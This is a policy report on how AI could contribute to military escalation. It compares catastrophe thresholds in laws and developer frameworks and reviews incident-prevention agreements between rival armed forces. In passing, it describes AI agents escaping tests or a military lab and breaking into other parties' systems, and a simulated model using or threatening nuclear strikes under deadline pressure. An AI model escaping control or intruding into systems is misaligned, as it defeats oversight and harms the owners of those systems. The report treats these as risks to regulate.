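SB 53 requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework with their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The large American laboratories had already written such documents voluntarily and revise them often, so this report gives the date of each version it describes.

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, described a catastrophe as large-scale devastation, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that a model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 uses similar figures for "severe harm". It tracks only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do before, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. Escalation between states is plausible and can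 be severe, but it is hard to measure and not new. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 refers to severe harm without giving a figure, and includes harmful manipulation among the capabilities it monitors.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired, reviews evidence for governments but sets no rules. It sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Its chapters cover subjects such as cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and the labour market, but none is about military escalation.

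| Document | Minimum deaths or damage | Harm through other people's reactions | Military use | Misattribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion | Arguably, if the model did one of three listed things | Lawful federal activity excluded | Not named |
| RAISE Act (New York, from January 2027) | Same as California | Same as California | Same as California | Not named |
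| EU AI Act | None for systemic risk; one death for a serious incident | Yes, if an incident leads to listed harm "indirectly" | Excluded if use is exclusively military | Not named |
| EU code of practice | None | Yes, through manipulation and risks to public security | Concerns models, whoever uses them | Not among the compulsory risks |
| Anthropic (2023) | Thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars | Unlikely, since the model must cause the harm directly | Not addressed | Not named |
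| OpenAI (April 2025) | Thousands killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Not among the risks it tracks | Not addressed | Not named |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | "Severe harm", without a figure | Yes, through manipulation | Not addressed | Not named |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | None | Partly, through manipulation and effects on society | No chapter | No chapter |

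The European documents most easily cover a crisis that grows out of a small incident, because they set no threshold for systemic risk and include public security. But this does not ensure that anyone will study such a crisis, and a developer with limited staff will probably begin with the four risks it has to assess.

### Taxonomies of AI risk

Researchers who classify AI risks often set the bar for a catastrophe much higher than legislators do. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) calls a risk catastrophic if it could kill at least 100 million people or do comparable moral harm. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reserves the word for risks that affect about 10 per cent of humanity, or roughly 800 million people. A nuclear war between India and Pakistan that killed 20 million people would fall short of the 100 million threshold, but a famine or economic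 collapse afterwards might bring the number affected above 800 million.

Grey and Segerie sort risks by cause. Misuse means that people harm others with AI, and misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its makers did not want. Systemic risks come from how AI systems interact with society, without anyone intending the result. They list autonomous weapons under misuse and call arms races and accidents "amplifiers" that make every other risk worse. A drone that strays across a border and a government that blames the wrong country do not fit easily into this scheme, since nobody misused the drone and it had no goals of its own. The systemic category comes closest, but most of its examples are slow changes such as mass unemployment and the erosion of shared facts, whereas a border crisis can be over in four days. Grey and Segerie accept that many risks have several causes.

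War appears in these lists, usually as a deliberate choice. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum include preventive war, in which one state attacks another to stop it from building an AI powerful enough to dominate everyone else. Their definition of catastrophe allows for "a set of related events", so a chain of reprisals could count as one catastrophe, whereas SB 53 requires a single incident.

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025), a collection of invented scenarios in which almost everyone dies, contains the most detailed escalation story. In that story, rival states guard their borders with millions of AI-controlled drones. During negotiations, leaders show toughness by programming tighter red lines into the drones. A minor border violation triggers an automatic counterattack, which crosses another red line, and the exchange grows into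 a world war. Leaders who want to stop it find that doing so is technically difficult and makes them look weak at home.

Critch and Tsimerman classify this as intentional killing by states, because someone decided in advance that the drones should kill. In the terms used for the cases above, it is closer to inadvertent escalation, since the leaders did not expect their red lines to set off a war. The label matters because deterrence is the remedy for intentional killing, whereas a badly chosen rule has to be changed before anyone crosses the line. The scenario comes with no estimate of how likely it is. In the RAND wargame with autonomous systems, two allies did hand their ships' missile defences over to machines, and their opponent hardly reacted.

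### From small wars to large ones

Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) argue in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* that research on AI and war has concentrated on a direct clash between great powers and neglected the smaller wars that could lead to one, such as civil wars, proxy wars and fights between regional rivals. They suggest that smaller wars may be within a factor of ten of great-power conflict in importance.

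Their main model is a chain of four factors:

P(great-power war | smaller conflict) = R(conflict) × R(involvement) × R(escalation) × (1 − R(de-escalation))

The first factor is how often smaller conflicts occur, the second is how often great powers join them on opposite sides, the third is how often this puts pressure on those powers to escalate, and the fourth is how often they fail to defuse it. The formula needs a correction for a smaller conflict that has already begun. The chance that it leads to a great-power war is the product of the last three factors, because how often such conflicts occur no longer matters. Multiplying all four gives the number of great-power wars to expect in a year.

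A second model covers slower effects. It multiplies the rate of great-power crises by the chance that a crisis becomes a war and by an "instability effect", which is 1.0 if smaller wars make no difference and higher if they worsen relations between great powers. Diplomats can reduce the risk in the first model by calming a particular dispute, such as the one between China and the Philippines at Second Thomas Shoal in the South China Sea, where an American defence treaty could apply. Reducing the risk in the second requires broader measures such as arms control.

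By Kempkey and colleagues' count, none of the Cold War's dozens of proxy conflicts led to a war between the superpowers. They attribute this to good management of a high risk. American early-warning systems produced 1,152 moderately serious false alarms between 1977 and 1984, or nearly three a week. In a study of 58 cases in which a great power had promised to defend an ally, the opponent escalated anyway about 41 per cent of the time. Leaders got through such moments because they had hours to decide, practised channels of communication, a shared understanding of nuclear red lines, and proxies whose actions they could disown. Kempkey and colleagues doubt that all four will survive once machines speed up decisions and forged images make messages harder to trust.

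The figures on false alarms are weaker evidence than they appear, because Kempkey and colleagues do not connect any of the alarms to a proxy war. But the record of zero great-power wars is also weaker evidence than it appears. If none of 50 proxy conflicts led to a great-power war, the true chance per conflict could still be as high as about 6 per cent, since at that rate there would be no great-power war in 50 conflicts about one time in 20. The count also depends on which states were great powers. American and Chinese soldiers fought each other in Korea for more than two years, so if China counts, the record is one in 50, or 2 per cent.

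Kempkey and colleagues also write that India and Pakistan have opposing great-power patrons for the first time. This is doubtful, because in their 1971 war the Soviet Union supported India while the United States and China supported Pakistan.

They put no numbers into either model and instead express their judgements in phrases based on a scale that British intelligence analysts use. The phrases describe only whether a factor will rise, not by how much. They consider it "somewhat likely" that AI will draw great powers further into smaller conflicts in the near term and make those conflicts harder to defuse, although better early warning could have the opposite effect. They are more confident that smaller wars speed up the spread of military AI. One Ukrainian system that scans drone footage flags roughly 12,000 Russian targets a week, and Kempkey and colleagues describe China, Russia, Iran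 and North Korea as sharing what they learn from the war. In their view, it is an open question whether this makes a great-power war more likely, partly because cheap drones seem to favour the defender.

The same paper considers terrorism and loss of control over AI. Drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022, which shows how quickly armed groups can adopt a new weapon. On loss of control, Kempkey and colleagues suggest that a government at war, short of time or staff, may deploy systems it does not fully trust. They call this the most speculative part of their argument.

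They conclude that the evidence poorly supports the usual view that smaller conflicts matter much less. But that view is about relative importance, and they estimate neither the size of smaller conflicts' effect nor the risk of great-power war to compare it with. They identify plausible routes from a small war to a large one but don't show that many wars are likely to follow them. They also set aside deaths in the smaller wars themselves, since that subject needs less new analysis, though a war between India and Pakistan could kill millions without any great power joining in.

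### Expected deaths, with invented numbers

Multiplying the deaths an event would cause by its probability gives the expected deaths, which can be compared between a single disaster and a long series of mostly harmless incidents. If AI creates a 0.1 per cent chance each year of an engineered pandemic that kills a million people, the expected deaths are 1,000 a year.

Suppose also that hostile states have 50 incidents a year, that each has a 1 per cent chance of becoming a crisis, and that each crisis has a 0.1 per cent chance of becoming a war that kills two million people. The expected toll is 50 × 0.01 × 0.001 × 2,000,000, which is also 1,000 deaths a year. On average, there would be a crisis every two years and a war every 2,000 years.

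| Guess changed | New value | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 1,000 |
| Incidents a year | 60 instead of 50 | 1,200 |
| Chance that an incident becomes a crisis | 3% instead of 1% | 3,000 |
| Chance that a crisis becomes a war | 0.2% instead of 0.1% | 2,000 |
| Deaths in the war | 20,000 instead of 2 million | 10 |
| Deaths in the war | 50 million instead of 2 million | 25,000 |

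If all four guesses were wrong by a factor of three in the same direction, the answer could be as low as 12 or as high as 81,000. Errors usually partly cancel, though, and if these were independent the typical error would be a factor of about nine, giving a range from about 110 to 9,000. The pandemic figure depends on only two guesses, so it would be off by a factor of nine only if both were wrong in the same direction. The comparison could therefore go either way, and a government that wanted to ignore one of the dangers could easily choose numbers that supported doing so.

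The first two guesses also depend on each other. A government that counts every stray drone will record far more than 50 incidents, but the number of crises will be the same, so the chance per incident must be lower. Counting crises directly would be better, but there are too few for a reliable average.

A fair comparison also has to count only the deaths that AI adds. By assumption, the pandemic risk comes entirely from AI, but the 50 incidents would have happened without it. If AI raises the number of incidents by 20 per cent, to 60, the expected deaths rise from 1,000 to 1,200. AI is responsible for the additional 200, one-fifth as many as from the pandemic. Even 200 may be too high if the extra incidents are milder than the others, as they may be when drones replace crewed aircraft.

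AI may also change how crises end. In the example, governments defuse 99.9 per cent of them. If forged evidence, bad advice or shorter warning times reduced that to 99.8 per cent, the chance of war would double and expected deaths would rise to 2,000, even with no additional incidents. If there were also 60 incidents, expected deaths would be 2,400, of which AI would account for 1,400, more than the pandemic. The case for worrying about AI and escalation therefore depends much less on the number of incidents than on a drop of 0.1 percentage points in the share that governments defuse. With one crisis every two years, nobody could detect that drop in the historical record.

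Neither calculation includes political escalation. Nobody died when Latvia's government fell or when South Korean drones flew over Pyongyang, so a comparison of expected deaths would give both episodes a value of zero.

### Should developers' rules cover war?

The rules for developers barely cover a danger that already exists. Drones cross hostile borders every month, and the Uppsala Conflict Data Program in Sweden recorded 61 active conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most since its data begin in 1946. The harm in these cases comes from a series of events and governments' responses to them, so a threshold for a single incident is likely to miss it. A law's definition of catastrophe also affects which tests developers run. In the simulated crises described above, GPT-5.2 was restrained when there was no deadline but used or threatened nuclear strikes when there was one. SB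 53 gives developers no particular reason to run such simulations, because giving an official bad advice is not on the law's list.

The military exclusions widen the gap, because in the United States and the EU the people most likely to use a model in a crisis work for institutions these laws don't cover. Those institutions have their own rules, but outsiders can seldom check whether they follow them.

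One argument for leaving the rules as they are is that a developer should answer only for what its models add to a danger, which in the first version of the example is 200 deaths, not 1,200. A developer can test whether a model helps a novice make a virus, but it can't test whether a minister will react in anger. No company could have foreseen that two stray drones would help bring down the Latvian government. None of the drones in the cases above is known to have run on a frontier model, so stricter rules for developers would not have prevented those incidents.

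War also has its own institutions, including armed forces, foreign ministries, courts and treaties, which is why the EU left military AI to international law. An emergency office in California or a financial regulator in New York would duplicate their work badly if it had to judge the risk of war over Taiwan. A list of every possible harm may also distract developers from the few they can prevent. Grey and Segerie report the argument that the most extreme risks should take priority because humanity could not learn from a disaster it did not survive.

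In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2025, researchers at RAND examined six theories of how AI might cause a major war, including a sudden shift in the balance of power, and concluded that it probably would not. Kempkey and colleagues acknowledge that the effects they describe may be small. But a low probability of war is consistent with the example above, in which war comes once in 2,000 years and the expected deaths still equal those from the pandemic.

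The argument for relying on other institutions is convincing for stray drones and decisions about war, but weaker where only the developer has the information, as when an agent escapes from a test and breaks into someone else's systems. No treaty on drones requires the developer to reveal that. A duty to keep records of what agents do, review them quickly and tell the victim would be a small burden and would not require anyone to predict a war.

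Responsibility for a model's advice to officials in a crisis is harder to assign, because the developer knows the model and the government knows how it will use it. In Elbaum and Panter's experiment, one added instruction cut a model's escalation score by 57 per cent, which suggests that the government's choices matter a great deal. Government buyers can ask for escalation tests before they sign a contract. Developers could also run such tests on any model they sell to a defence ministry, whether or not the result legally counts as a catastrophic risk.

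## Agreements for handling incidents between rivals

American AI laws require developers to report incidents to state officials, but those officials don't have to tell the country affected. Rival armed forces have sometimes agreed to do more. In 1972 the American and Soviet navies adopted common rules for close encounters and agreed to meet every year to raise complaints about breaches. Most later proposals, including those for drones and AI, borrow from that agreement.

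### The navies' rules of 1972

In the 1960s, American and Soviet ships shadowed each other so closely that they sometimes collided. Soviet destroyers scraped the American destroyer Walker twice in the Sea of Japan in May 1967, and a year later a Soviet bomber crashed into the sea after flying low past an American aircraft carrier. The United States proposed talks in 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in 1970. The negotiators needed only two nine-day sessions to reach an agreement. Smith's *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* attributes the speed to naval staffs treating the talks as a practical matter and keeping them away from political attention.

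The agreement sets rules for captains when their ships meet. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) lists the main duties, including avoiding collisions, staying out of the other side's formations and keeping surveillance ships at a safe distance from what they are watching. Captains must also announce their movements with standard international signals. They may not simulate attacks on the other side's ships or shine searchlights at their bridges, and pilots may not perform aerobatics above them.

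The text gives no distance in metres. The negotiators left the figure to a committee, which never settled on one. A fixed distance would have been easier to check, but an aggressive captain would also have known exactly how close he could come.

Naval officers from the two sides meet each year to review incidents, and between meetings they send complaints through naval attachés instead of foreign ministers, so neither government has to accuse the other in public. A captain who expects his counterparts to bring photographs to the next review has a reason to avoid provoking them.

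The main evidence that the agreement worked comes from people who ran it. John Lehman, the US Navy secretary, said in 1985 that incidents were far rarer than in the 1960s and early 1970s. Relations between the two countries also improved in 1972, which could explain some of the fall. But relations had been poor for years by 1985, so better relations can hardly explain why incidents were still rare.

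The rules did not stop two Soviet warships from deliberately bumping the American ships Yorktown and Caron in the Black Sea in February 1988. The Soviet ships did this because Moscow denied that the American ships had a right to sail through its territorial waters. The two countries agreed on a common interpretation of that right the following year.

### The agreements of 1989 and 2014

The United States and the Soviet Union signed a second agreement, the *Agreement on the Prevention of Dangerous Military Activities* (United Nations, 1990), in Moscow in June 1989. It covers four dangers: entering the other side's territory by mistake, using lasers harmfully, disrupting activities in areas that both sides have marked for special caution, and interfering with command networks. If one of these leads to an incident, the two sides must end it without threatening or using force.

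About 20 navies with ships in the Pacific, including those of the United States and China, adopted the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea at a meeting in Qingdao in April 2014. The code gives captains a shared list of signals and radio phrases, and advises them not to aim guns, missiles or targeting radars at one another. It does not cover coast guards, which are involved in many of the confrontations in the South China Sea.

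| Agreement | Who adopted it | Binding? | Craft with no one aboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents at Sea, 1972 | United States and Soviet Union | Yes | Aircraft excluded, because the text covers only "manned" ones; warships must also have a crew |
| Dangerous Military Activities, 1989 | United States and Soviet Union | Yes | Apparently included, because the text covers any military aircraft |
| Unplanned Encounters at Sea, 2014 | About 20 Pacific navies | No | No specific rules |

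Even where an agreement includes drones, its procedures depend on someone being able to answer. The 1989 agreement relies on radio calls and visual signals between the intruder and the forces that find it. A remote pilot may not see a signal, and a drone on a programmed route cannot reply.

The rules offered little help in a dispute in December 2016. A Chinese naval crew seized an American underwater drone off the Philippines while the ship that had launched it was trying to recover it. The Americans radioed to ask for it back, but the Chinese sailed away with it. China returned the drone five days later, after diplomatic protests.

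China and the United States also signed agreements in 1998 and 2014, but CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021) notes that incidents between them continued. In 2023 the Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese interceptions of American aircraft in two years, more than in the previous decade. One reason may be that China objects to American surveillance flights near its coast, however carefully the pilots fly. Rules about how to behave when forces meet do not settle whether one side should be there, which was also the dispute in the Black Sea in 1988.

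### A version for autonomous systems

In a 2021 paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement." It would cover military systems that operate without constant human control, mainly in the air and at sea.

An officer can follow an instruction such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", and can depart from the wording of an order that no longer makes sense. An autonomous vessel follows its program even when its commander would have wanted something else. If the vessel makes a dangerous turn, a rival state cannot tell whether the cause was an order, a fault or a rule that someone wrote months earlier for a different situation.

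Horowitz and Scharre look for a precedent in prize law, the rules that European states developed over centuries for capturing ships in wartime. Captains at sea were out of contact with their governments, so states agreed in advance which ships they could attack, how ships should identify themselves and how to treat the crews. The proposed agreement would do something similar for machines, and could include:

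- rules on how autonomous craft behave near other countries' forces;
- notice before a state sends such craft into a disputed area;
- talks between armed forces, and possibly a hotline for incidents in progress;
- lights, paint or radio broadcasts that show how autonomous a craft is;
- areas that autonomous craft may not enter.

The best rules would enforce themselves because a state that broke them would hurt itself. An army that kills prisoners, for example, gives its enemies a reason to fight to the death. One country could also act alone by announcing that its autonomous ships will never fire first but will always fire back. If its rivals adopted the same rule, none of their machines would start a fight. However, a machine that mistook a collision or a warning shot for an attack would return fire, as its owner had promised.

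Markings have a similar weakness. Rivals will trust them only if states have little to gain by lying. Many craft also switch between remote and autonomous control during a single trip. Horowitz and Scharre warn that a signal others trust but misunderstand could be worse than no signal.

The proposal still has supporters but has not become an agreement. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, gave CNAS $100,000 to study its feasibility. After a workshop, one participant thought people had spent more hours that day on such measures for uncrewed systems than in all the time before, according to Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks*. In 2026 Horowitz returned to the idea in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, describing it as a forum for sharing information about military systems that use machine learning. The forum could build on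 the existing talks between the United States and China about incidents at sea. It is easier to agree on than rules of behaviour but would restrain the two countries less.

### The United States and China in 2026

Trump and Xi agreed at their Washington summit in September 2026 to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a channel for AI incidents. The American documents call these "SI incidents", because Trump's administration calls AI "super intelligence", while the Chinese documents call them AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that nobody has said which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026), the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, still described the channel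 as a plan in a speech on 10 November. It would carry rapid warnings of serious incidents involving either country's models.

In a separate project, the Chinese and American armed forces agreed in September to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", according to China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). Their officers met in Washington on 2 and 3 November and discussed additional channels, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). In mid-November, Церковный (2026), in *США и Китай готовят меморандум для предотвращения военных инцидентов*, relayed a *South China Morning Post* report that disagreements within the American administration were slowing the memorandum.

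Officials could therefore be unsure which of the two arrangements covers an incident involving a drone or AI agent. If a Chinese naval drone with a faulty navigation program rammed an American ship, the military channel would seem the natural place to discuss it. But if an AI model escaped from a Chinese army laboratory and broke into an American port's computers, either channel might apply, and officials would lose time deciding which to use.

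Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This is broader than the principle Xi and Biden accepted in 2024, which concerned nuclear weapons. But *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how it would work. Its scope is also unclear. A rule limited to major operations would not cover a patrol drone's decision to chase a ship, but in the same interview Bessent spoke of "any military decisions", which would.

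### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments meeting at the United Nations in Geneva agreed to spend two years working out rules on lethal autonomous weapons. The rules could be binding or optional, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had wanted to start negotiating a rulebook at once. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that campaigners blamed Russia and the United States for weakening the result. The talks take place under a weapons convention whose 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text.

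Rules from the Geneva talks would not cover most of the drones that have caused crises. The talks concern weapons that can choose and attack targets on their own, whereas the drones over Pyongyang dropped leaflets, and the Gerbera drones that reached Poland apparently carried no explosives. The two drones that hit the depot at Rēzekne might be covered if they had target-seeking software, which nobody has confirmed.

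### Three objections

Rivals may not want clear rules. An article in Lawfare, an American website on national security law, argues that lying is easier when a technology leaves little evidence of what its user intended, and easier still when there are no rules for judging the user's actions. It also suggests that states may use military AI to do more damage while staying below the level that would provoke retaliation.

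The 1972 agreement partly answers this, because the two navies gave up much of their harassment of each other even though both had gained from it. But a captain who cut across a rival's bow risked his own ship and sailors, while a government that sends a drone risks only the drone and so has less reason to accept limits. Horowitz and Scharre give a discouraging precedent from the First World War, when submarines could obey prize law only by surfacing, which exposed them to attack, and Germany turned to unrestricted submarine warfare.

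Software is also harder to inspect than a missile. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) lists the ability to verify compliance as one of the conditions that make an agreement feasible. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors under a 1987 treaty measured the neutrons from a Soviet missile's warheads to tell whether it was a banned type or a permitted one that looked the same from outside. Inspectors have no comparable way to measure what an AI system will do.

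Horowitz and Scharre reply that a rule about behaviour needs no such inspection, since a ship's crew can see whether a drone keeps its distance. But this only checks past behaviour. As with the Cold War's proxy conflicts, a clean record does not rule out a real risk. A drone that has passed rival ships correctly 100 times might still break the rule in about 3 per cent of encounters, and its owner can change the software overnight.

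Finally, a hotline only helps if the other side answers. After a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane in April 2001, Chinese officials did not take the American ambassador's calls for hours. When the United States shot down the Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. North Korea stopped answering its lines to the South in April 2023, 18 months before South Korean drones flew over Pyongyang.

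Refusing to answer a rival's call can be a form of protest, and an official without instructions may not be allowed to say anything. Chinese officers have also argued that reliable communication would only encourage the Americans to patrol more boldly, a moral-hazard argument also made about drones. Answers may also be false. In February 2018 American officers in Syria asked the Russian military about a force advancing on their position. The Russians said it was not theirs, and American air strikes then killed Russian mercenaries.

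India and Pakistan used their hotline to arrange the ceasefire of May 2025, but by then both sides wanted to stop fighting. Yearly naval reviews have an advantage over hotlines because the officers meet on a fixed date, usually long after an incident, when it is easier to admit a mistake.

### Which incidents could rules help with?

Accidents are the easiest incidents to handle. In December 2017 an Indian drone crossed into Chinese-held territory near Sikkim after a technical failure. *Armed UAVs in conflict escalation and inter-State crisis*, a 2018 study by Woodhams and Borrie for the UN's disarmament research institute, reports that China protested that India had "invaded" its airspace but that diplomats settled the matter. India said it had immediately told Chinese border forces and asked for help finding the drone.

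Advance notice would make such explanations more believable, because a government can invent an excuse after a crash but has to plan ahead to file a false flight notice. As an invented example, suppose that 80 per cent of crossings are accidents, and that the drone had a matching notice in 90 per cent of accidents but only 30 per cent of deliberate crossings. If the other side finds a matching notice, the chance that the crossing was deliberate falls from 20 to about 8 per cent (0.06 ÷ 0.78). If it finds none, the chance rises to about 64 per cent (0.14 ÷ 0.22), which would justify demanding an explanation but hardly an air strike. Armed forces will not announce secret flights, so a notice system would mostly cover routine patrols.

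Diversion by a third party is harder to handle by agreement, because the state that diverts a drone may not be the one that has to explain the incident. Ukraine and the Baltic states could agree to exchange flight data within hours, which would have shortened the three days Ukraine took to confirm that the Rēzekne drones were its own, but such an agreement would not bind Russia. The nearest existing rule is the 1989 ban on interfering with command networks, but it protected only American and Soviet forces. Russia will not switch off the transmitters that defend its ports while Ukraine is attacking those ports.

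Rules can do little against deliberate provocation except remove excuses for it. If the two Koreas had agreed to notify each other of drone flights, a president who wanted a reaction, as the judges believe Yoon did, would presumably have broken the agreement. The rule might still have helped the Joint Chiefs, who could have objected that the flights broke the agreement as well as being unwise.

When nobody knows who is operating a drone or an AI agent, a government may not know whom to contact. Radio identification for lawful drones would help investigators at an airport like Copenhagen's rule out hobbyists and the police, but a spy would not switch it on. A government could also ask its rivals privately whether a drone or an AI agent was theirs. An honest "no" would narrow the search only if the government answering knew what its own officers, companies and laboratories were doing. South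 Korea's military apparently did not know this in January 2026.
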